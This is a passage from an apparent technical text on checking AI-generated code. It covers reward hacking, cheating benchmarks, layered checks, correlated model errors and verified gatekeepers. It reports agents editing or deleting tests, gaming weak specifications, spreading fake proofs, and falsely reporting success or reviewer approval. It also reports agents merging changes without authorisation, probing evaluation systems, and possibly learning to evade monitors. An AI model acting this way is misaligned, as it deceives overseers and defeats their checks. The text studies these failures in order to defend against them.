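A developer who watches only the pass rate will think that training is going well. But the false acceptance rate in the acceptance formula has risen from 2% to 89%, though nobody has changed the checker. Real training algorithms adjust the model differently, but they shift it in the same direction. Error rates measured on the old model are therefore a poor guide to those of the new one.

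The shortcut spreads only if the model sometimes tries it and it passes more often than honest work. On an easy task that honest attempts pass 95% of the time, it would slowly die out. On a hard task that they pass only 5% of the time, its odds grow 18-fold each round, taking it from 1% of attempts to 77% in two rounds. On a task whose tests are broken, honest attempts never pass, so any shortcut that ever passes will take over. Developers should remove such tasks before training.

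An audit can change the incentive without catching every shortcut. Suppose it detects a share d of the shortcuts that pass and scores them zero. The expected score of a shortcut is then 0.9(1 − d), which is lower than that of honest work on the original task once d exceeds a third. On the hard task, d would have to exceed 94%. If a detected shortcut scores −3 instead of zero, a d of 24% is enough on the hard task.

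A false acceptance can also spread through selection, without any training. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The system added each submission that passed to a library that every agent could read (Import AI, 2026). One agent found a hole in the lightweight program that checked the proofs, and tbreak reports that fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through the group in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, according to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026). About a quarter reported the problem, but nobody was actively monitoring the agents' feedback tool.

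### Training on proofs

A verifier can pass programs that don't do the intended task if the specification is weak, even though it seems a safer source of reward than a test suite. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write verified Dafny programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then examined the programs and found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work over several turns, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in more than the specifications, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was spurious.

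A model can also weaken a good specification, or assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a reward that removes the incentive to do either. Their training method compares attempts at the same task, so it can't learn from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt fails. To avoid this, they give partial credit, Ω, for the weighted share of proof obligations that the verifier could prove. If only the three postconditions of `split` counted, the version that rounds each share separately would score 2/3, because it meets all of them except the one on the sum.

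They fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. The full score of a submission is

s = Ω − A − 3B + 2V

Here A is 1 if the submission changed the specification, B is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and V is 1 if it passed the verifier with both the specification and the proof intact. Otherwise each is 0.

| Submission | Score |
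|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Verified only by changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The model wrote verified code for 93.5% of tasks on new programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code, up from 66.1%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the share reached only 71.0%. On tasks based on real GitHub issues, the verified share rose from 56.3% to 100%, but those proofs concern a separate Python program that models the corrected behaviour. When the agent also had to supply the actual patch, the share of issues whose patch passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, a smaller gain but more convincing evidence of useful work. The audit can detect only the kinds of cheating its designers listed, and it does not address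 a specification that was too weak from the start.

If the model also writes the specification, rewarding it only for passing verification favours contracts with almost nothing to prove. *Re:Form* (2025) adds a reward that the model earns if Dafny can prove its contract is at least as strong as a reference contract. Each program in the training set therefore needs a trustworthy reference contract.

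Le-Anh and colleagues apply their test for useful assertions, described earlier, before training instead of during it. They use an assertion for training only if it rejects at least 90% of the faulty versions it could be expected to catch. The model learns by imitating these assertions, so it never receives a reward it could exploit. This training more than doubled Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score for exposing faults, to 0.68, and raised its score for holding on correct runs to 0.81.

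A model trained on a faulty reward can carry what it learns over to other tasks. The experiments in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to game tasks where this did little harm. The rate of successful gaming on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer. Even so, a team that fine-tunes a model on its own test suite should check how the tuned model behaves on other tasks.

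### ImpossibleBench

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tests, because a pass may come from honest work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. For `split`, such a test would expect a 100-cent payment to produce shares worth 101 cents. The researchers told the models to follow the written description and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it, so a model that passed had broken its instructions.

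The benchmark has 349 project tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each has one version that changes a single expected answer and another that adds a test contradicting an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code to fit the tests.

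Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the contest problems than on the project tasks. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the project tasks, changing the wording from loose to strict reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

These figures come from tasks where no correct solution can pass the tests, unlike most real tasks. Some passes may also result from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", which matched the faulty test but contradicted the task, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misread the request. The models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the method still works. A team can add a few impossible tasks to its own trials and see whether its agent stops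 or finds a way to pass.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers newer models. The security company gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The results for some of the 20 models are:

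| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. "Cheating" here covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, so outsiders can't check what counts as cheating in each one. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to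 AI developers.

Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants a shortcut in each task, such as a ready-made answer, and doesn't expressly forbid using it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Gray Swan puts GPT-6 Astra, probably the same model, below 10%. One Anthropic model cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of tasks such as writing reports. In later results reported by IT Brew, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, and Grok had 78%. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, said that an instruction such as "do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

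Capability doesn't explain well why some models cheat more than others. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found no such trend, according to Help Net Security. The institute attributes the differences mainly to training. On Gray Swan's test, some of the strongest models cheat least.

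Rates in everyday work appear to be lower than in most of these tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted all the tests. At that rate, a team that runs 500 sessions a month would have about ten cases of each kind. The ranking of models can help a team choose one, but published rates can't replace a trial on the team's own tasks.

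### Separating the generator from the check

An agent usually works in the same folder as the tests, with an account that can change both the code and the tests. Most defences remove some of that access.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can't edit | Changing or deleting a failing test | A person has to correct tests that really are wrong |
| Held-out tests | Code that fits only the visible tests | Writing and replacing them, and more failures on honest work |
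| Rerun in a clean environment | Passes that depend on altered tools or leftover files | Build time, and fixed versions of every dependency |
| Separate credentials | Reading hidden tests, approving one's own work | Setup, and delays when the agent needs more access |
| Limited feedback | Working out the hidden tests by trial and error | Fewer successful repairs |

Making the tests read-only is the easiest of these. Zhong and colleagues found that it preserved performance on ordinary tasks and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It didn't stop models from writing code to fit the tests they could read. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because a request in English rarely specifies every detail the tests check.

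A good compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others for the final decision. Held-out tests are less useful for working out why a candidate failed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking and found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while a language model judging the agent's work was very effective in clear cases. This hardly matters for acceptance, because a candidate that fails a valid held-out test is wrong whether or not the agent cheated.

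Properties and contracts need less secrecy than examples. An agent that knows ten test payments can write code for only those ten, but if the test checks that the shares add up on thousands of new random payments, the agent has to write code that produces correct totals, at least within the range of inputs the test uses. The final run of a property-based test should therefore use a wider range than the agent has seen, as well as a new random seed. With a Dafny contract, the agent can read everything, as long as the build server restores the original contract and audits the proof for gaps.

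For the clean rerun, the build server takes only the files that the task required the agent to change, adds its own copies of the tests and settings, and runs everything from scratch. It ignores the agent's reports of earlier results. Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace the rerun, because in the AI Security Institute's tests, models that had cheated identified the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time when asked.

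The agent's account should have no access to the hidden tests, the build server's settings or the final approval. Zhang found agents that merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. In an AI Security Institute test that a setup error had made unsolvable, a model used an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The systems' security prevented any damage, and an instruction in the prompt would have been a poor substitute for it.

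A second model can watch for cheating, but a deterministic check should still make the final decision. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger projects. Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't close this gap. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which only 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. Mazeika also warns that a model trained on the monitor's verdicts may learn to evade the monitor.

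### How much the error message should reveal

A detailed error message helps a model repair its work, but it also shows the model what the check tests. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary project tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

The harm depends on how much the message reveals. With 20 hidden tests, a message that lists the failures reveals up to 20 pass-or-fail results per submission, or 200 over ten submissions, while a single verdict on the whole set reveals only ten. Even with a single verdict, each resubmission gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass, so the hidden tests should return one verdict and allow only one or two submissions. If a team shows the agent a hidden test to help it fix a bug, the team needs a new hidden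 test to replace it.

Compiler and verifier errors can give full detail, because they concern rules that apply to every input. Ma and colleagues' reward did much better than a pass-or-fail one because it used the verifier's diagnostics. When a visible property-based test fails, the message should include the broken rule as well as the counterexample. In the PGS experiments described earlier, naming the broken rule helped models more than showing the expected output, and a rule is also harder to satisfy with a special case.

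The agent also needs a way to stop when it finds an error in the task. Zhong and colleagues let models do this by asking for human help. On project tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Someone has to answer these requests promptly, or the team will be tempted to turn the option off.

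The same trade-off applies to policy rules for the production database. If a message lists every type of data store the agent may not delete, the agent can also learn which types the list omits. The rule that allows only one named change doesn't have this weakness, so the agent can read all of it.

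## Combining the checks and deciding what a person must judge

A team that uses agents for real work needs several checks, because a type checker can't detect that a payment is a cent short and a proof about `split` doesn't stop an agent from deleting the database. The team has to choose the checks, put them in order and decide what to leave to a person.

### Assembling the pipeline

It helps to begin with the harms, because a team that begins with its existing tools tends to check only what those tools can check. For the payment company, the list might start like this:

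| Harm | Check | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The shares don't add up to the payment | Property-based test, then a proof | The contract |
| The wrong payees get the money | The same test and proof | Confirmation that the contract matches what the payees agreed |
| Two requests pay the same invoice twice | Model checker, described below | A rule against double payment, and a model of the service |
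| A change deletes the database | Policy rule on the saved plan | The list of changes the request allows |
| A migration blocks payments | Rehearsal on a restored backup | The longest acceptable interruption |
| An agent weakens the tests | Clean rerun with the team's own tests | Approval of any change to a test |

If no check covers a harm, a person has to look for it in every change that could cause it. The rest of the procedure is:

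1. Agree on the specification with whoever made the request, before the model writes any code.
2. Run the fast checks after every edit, and return their errors to the agent.
3. Stop after three or four failed repairs, start afresh once or twice, then pass the task to a person. Treat a timeout as a failure, and stop at once if the agent reports a conflict in the task.
4. Merge the candidate with the latest accepted code, then run the slow checks and the held-back tests in a clean environment.
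5. Release exactly what passed, and record the result.

The final checks run after the merge because two changes can pass separately but fail when combined. One agent might change `split` to return a dictionary of payees while another writes reporting code that treats the result as a list. Each change works with the original code, but after the merge the reporting code receives a dictionary.

The record should identify the exact candidate, the code it was merged with, and the versions of the checkers, tests, contracts and policy rules. It should also include any random seed and the name of the person who approved the specification. If the team discovers in March that a policy rule has contained a misspelt field since January, it can then use the records to find which changes relied on that rule and examine them again.

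### What three checks let through

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 candidates for many different tasks, and 400 of them are faulty. Each candidate must pass three checks, none of which rejects correct candidates.

| Check | Time per candidate | Faulty candidates it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | 10 seconds | 80% |
| Property-based test | 1 minute | 25% |
| Trial in staging | 30 minutes | 50% |

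If the checks err independently, the number of faulty candidates that pass all three is

400 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 40

The 600 correct candidates pass too, so the company accepts 640, of which about 6% are faulty.

The order of the checks affects how much machine time they take, but not this result. In the order shown, only 680 candidates reach staging, and the checks take about 358 hours. In the reverse order they take 515 hours. The total is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of each check's time divided by the share of faulty candidates it rejects. Here those figures are 50, 80 and 3,600 seconds. If the type checker took more than 16 seconds, running it second would take less total time, provided the tests can run without it.

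Extra checks also reject some correct work. If each of the three independently rejected 5% of correct candidates, the company would lose 86 of its 600.

The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose 40 of the 400 faulty candidates come from a misread request, and every check is based on the same misreading. For example, the request might be to deduct a fee before splitting a payment, while the code, the property and the staging example all deduct it afterwards. All 40 pass. If the other 360 pass at the same rates as before, another 36 faulty candidates are accepted, so 76 of the 676 accepted candidates are faulty, or 11%.

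A fourth check that stops half of the ordinary faults would reduce this to 58 of 658, or 9%. Even a perfect fourth check would leave the 40 misreadings, which would be 6% of what the company accepts. If a person read the specifications first and caught 30 of the 40, the figure would fall to 7% without a fourth check.

Measuring each check separately can understate how many faulty candidates pass all of them. In this example, the checks would pass 82%, 32.5% and 55% of all faulty candidates, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 59 false acceptances instead of 76. A team measuring its error rates should run every check on every faulty candidate in the sample, even after one check has rejected the candidate, and count how many candidates pass them all.

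### How often errors overlap

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported that separately written programs were individually extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Some advocates of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

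In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the repeat, they gave the same specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked each model for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an entry test of 200 cases. When these programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times.

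Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the coding tools.

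Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming. But one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one bad program but can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

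*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. No combination of models did better than the best single model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a second program would be most useful. The calculation treats all tests of the same kind as equally difficult, so some of this overlap may come from hard inputs rather than shared mistakes. Hard inputs limit a vote just as much as shared mistakes do.

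Models also share errors outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

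It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' programs failed in more distinct ways. The first result comes mainly from test questions with fixed answers and the second from code, which may explain the difference.

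A team that checks `split` against a second program should have a different model write that program. Preferably, the team should also check `split` against something no model wrote, such as real payments from last year, worked examples from the person who made the request, or the old version of the program. A compiler doesn't take the request as input, so it can't repeat a misreading of it or detect one.

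### What a model reviewer adds

A language model that reviews a change can look for harms that nobody has written a rule for, which an ordinary checker can't do. For example, it might flag that a new log file contains account numbers, or that the request doesn't specify when to deduct the fee. It can also work directly from the English request.

An AI reviewer may settle an ambiguity without mentioning it. Shashank tested a prompt for a product-launch email that asked for a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence about a benefit after each of them, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. Read literally, this is impossible, because the prompt requires seven sentences. Claude Opus reviewed emails from three models against a checklist and passed all 33 items. It had reasonably assumed that the greeting didn't count, but it didn't report that every email would fail if the greeting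 did count. A reviewer may also favour its own model's work, or accept a comment in the code as proof that the security team has approved it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a model reviewer misses half of the faulty candidates. Adding it as a fourth check reduces the 76 false acceptances to 38 if its errors are independent of the other checks' errors, and to 58 if it shares the misreading. Using it *instead* of the property-based test raises the false acceptances to 112 of 712 accepted candidates, or 16%, assuming it shares the misreading. A model reviewer should therefore be able to block a change or ask a question, but never to overrule a failed check. Its objections will sometimes be wrong, so a person needs a way to dismiss them.

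### Three settings

How many checks are worth having depends on how much harm a faulty candidate would do. With 76 faulty candidates among 676, accepting everything that passes makes sense only if the harm from a faulty one is less than about eight times the benefit of a correct one. That may be true of a script that draws a chart for a meeting, but it isn't true of a payment service.

| | Internal script | Payment service | Production infrastructure |
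|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A wrong chart and a wasted hour | Wrong payments that are hard to recover | Lost data or a long outage |
| Checks before release | Type checker and a few examples | Strict types, property-based tests, and proofs for the code that calculates and records payments | Saved plan, a rule that lists the allowed changes, and a rehearsal |
| Kept from the agent | Nothing | Some tests, the final random seed, and write access to the contract | Production credentials and the power to approve |
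| Release | Run it on a copy of the data | Canary | Apply the saved plan in stages |
| Left to a person | Whether the output looks sensible | What the contract should say, and any change to it | Deletions, replacements, new permissions, and when to take a step that can't be undone |

A change's access matters more than its size here. A ten-line clean-up script with permission to delete production files belongs in the last column, even if it is only for internal use.

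The payment service also needs a check for requests that arrive at the same time, which the earlier tests of `split` don't cover. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) gives the example of a shop with one item left and two customers. The program checks that stock is above zero, then subtracts one. If it runs the check for both customers before subtracting for either, stock falls to −1. A property-based test of the subtraction alone would pass, because the arithmetic is right. A model checker finds the fault by trying every possible order of the steps in a small model of the program. The payment team could use one to look for an order of events in which the service pays an invoice twice.

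Eisele had an agent write the code, the model and a proof, and warns that the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. The rule being proved can also be too weak. For example, a shop that refuses every order still meets the requirement that stock never fall below zero.

For the payment service, someone who knows the business has to decide whether to deduct the fee first and what happens when a payee closes an account during a refund.

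For infrastructure, the rule can approve routine requests such as more storage, so people have time to examine the rest. A plan that replaces a database should go to someone who knows what the database contains. That person should see the resource's name, the number of records and the age of the last backup the team has actually restored, because a line in the plan that reads "1 to destroy" gives little basis for a decision.

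### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for overseeing AI systems themselves, including ones that act in the physical world. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

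Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally, just as nobody has to understand the agent that edited the Terraform file. The Terraform example is a rough, small-scale version of the proposal, with the plan as the world model, the policy rule as the specification and OPA as the verifier. It also shows why the world model is the hard part. A contract for `split` relates inputs to outputs, so checking it requires only the code. Checking a rule that no customer may lose money requires a model of what happens afterwards, and even Terraform's plan leaves out downtime and deleted backups.

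The proposal ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level has no model, and the next has a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited and, above those, models that provably follow from the laws of physics. The proposal ranks specifications on a separate scale, up to a complete account of everything people might want in any context.

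People are difficult to model, so the proposal allows the world model to include a set of things a person might do. The verifier then has to show that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. Choosing the set is difficult because a narrow one may omit what somebody actually does, while a very broad one may include behaviour that makes almost any action unsafe, so that nothing useful passes verification.

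Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide comparable guarantees, because testers may miss a serious failure and an AI may behave differently when it can recognise a test. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

### What has come of the proposal

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the skills anyway.

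In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised programme, which runs until the end of 2027. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, the current director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. One candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme showed that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

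Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proofs, what people have to trust will shrink to the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to audit them. How much AI can help still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is, which Ammann lists as an open question.

### Objections and replies

The main objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that most AI threats people worry about are too complex to turn into one. Dickson writes that a model would have to simulate a new virus in a human body over years to predict precisely how it would affect people. The leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need detailed starting measurements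 of the body, and a Google research team took years to map about a millionth of one brain.

Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander as an example of what formal verification can achieve. Engineers used it to guarantee that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. This didn't guarantee a landing, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Even with a proof about a physical machine, someone must still confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no altered parts or manufacturing faults. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection about biology. It supports verifying software but argues that this can't replace other work on AI safety.

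Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about complexity and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

This guarantee allows for errors in the model, but it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps, and somebody would have to establish that error rate by observation.

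The second reply is that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But the AI's knowledge may take a form that no person can audit. The AI also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan that the specification covers. The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate enough to support a guarantee.

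A commenter on Dickson's essay argues that it attacks a stronger claim than anyone made. Supporters of the approach had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce *certain* pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body. This answers much of the objection about modelling. However, the specification is weaker, because a newly designed pathogen wouldn't be on the list. An inspector would also still have to confirm that the machine runs the verified software.

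Developments since 2024 have partly supported both sides. AI can now write proofs on a large enough scale that the work on Signal was possible in four weeks. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain difficult. The Signal proof required a model of a processor, but people designed that processor and published what each instruction does. Nobody has a comparable description of how the immune system works or how readers respond to a political rumour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but says that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct".

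A gatekeeper is much more practical where the AI can act only through software. Shashank built one for an assistant that handles returns for an online shop. The language model proposes each action, and a 91-line program decides whether to carry it out. Allowing for any proposal the model might make, a solver proved that 8 of the 9 rules it could check would hold, even if a customer's message had manipulated the model. The ninth rule conflicted with another, so no program could always obey both. Without the gatekeeper, the solver immediately found a proposal that would pay a $406 refund in the first turn of the conversation.

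In 18 trial conversations, three Claude models never proposed anything that the gatekeeper had to block, so those trials alone would have been weak evidence that it worked. Six of the eight faults that Shashank planted in the gatekeeper would also have stayed hidden as long as the model followed the rules. The proof covers only which refunds the program allows, given the information it receives, so if a customer claims to have returned a coat, someone in the warehouse still has to open the box and check.
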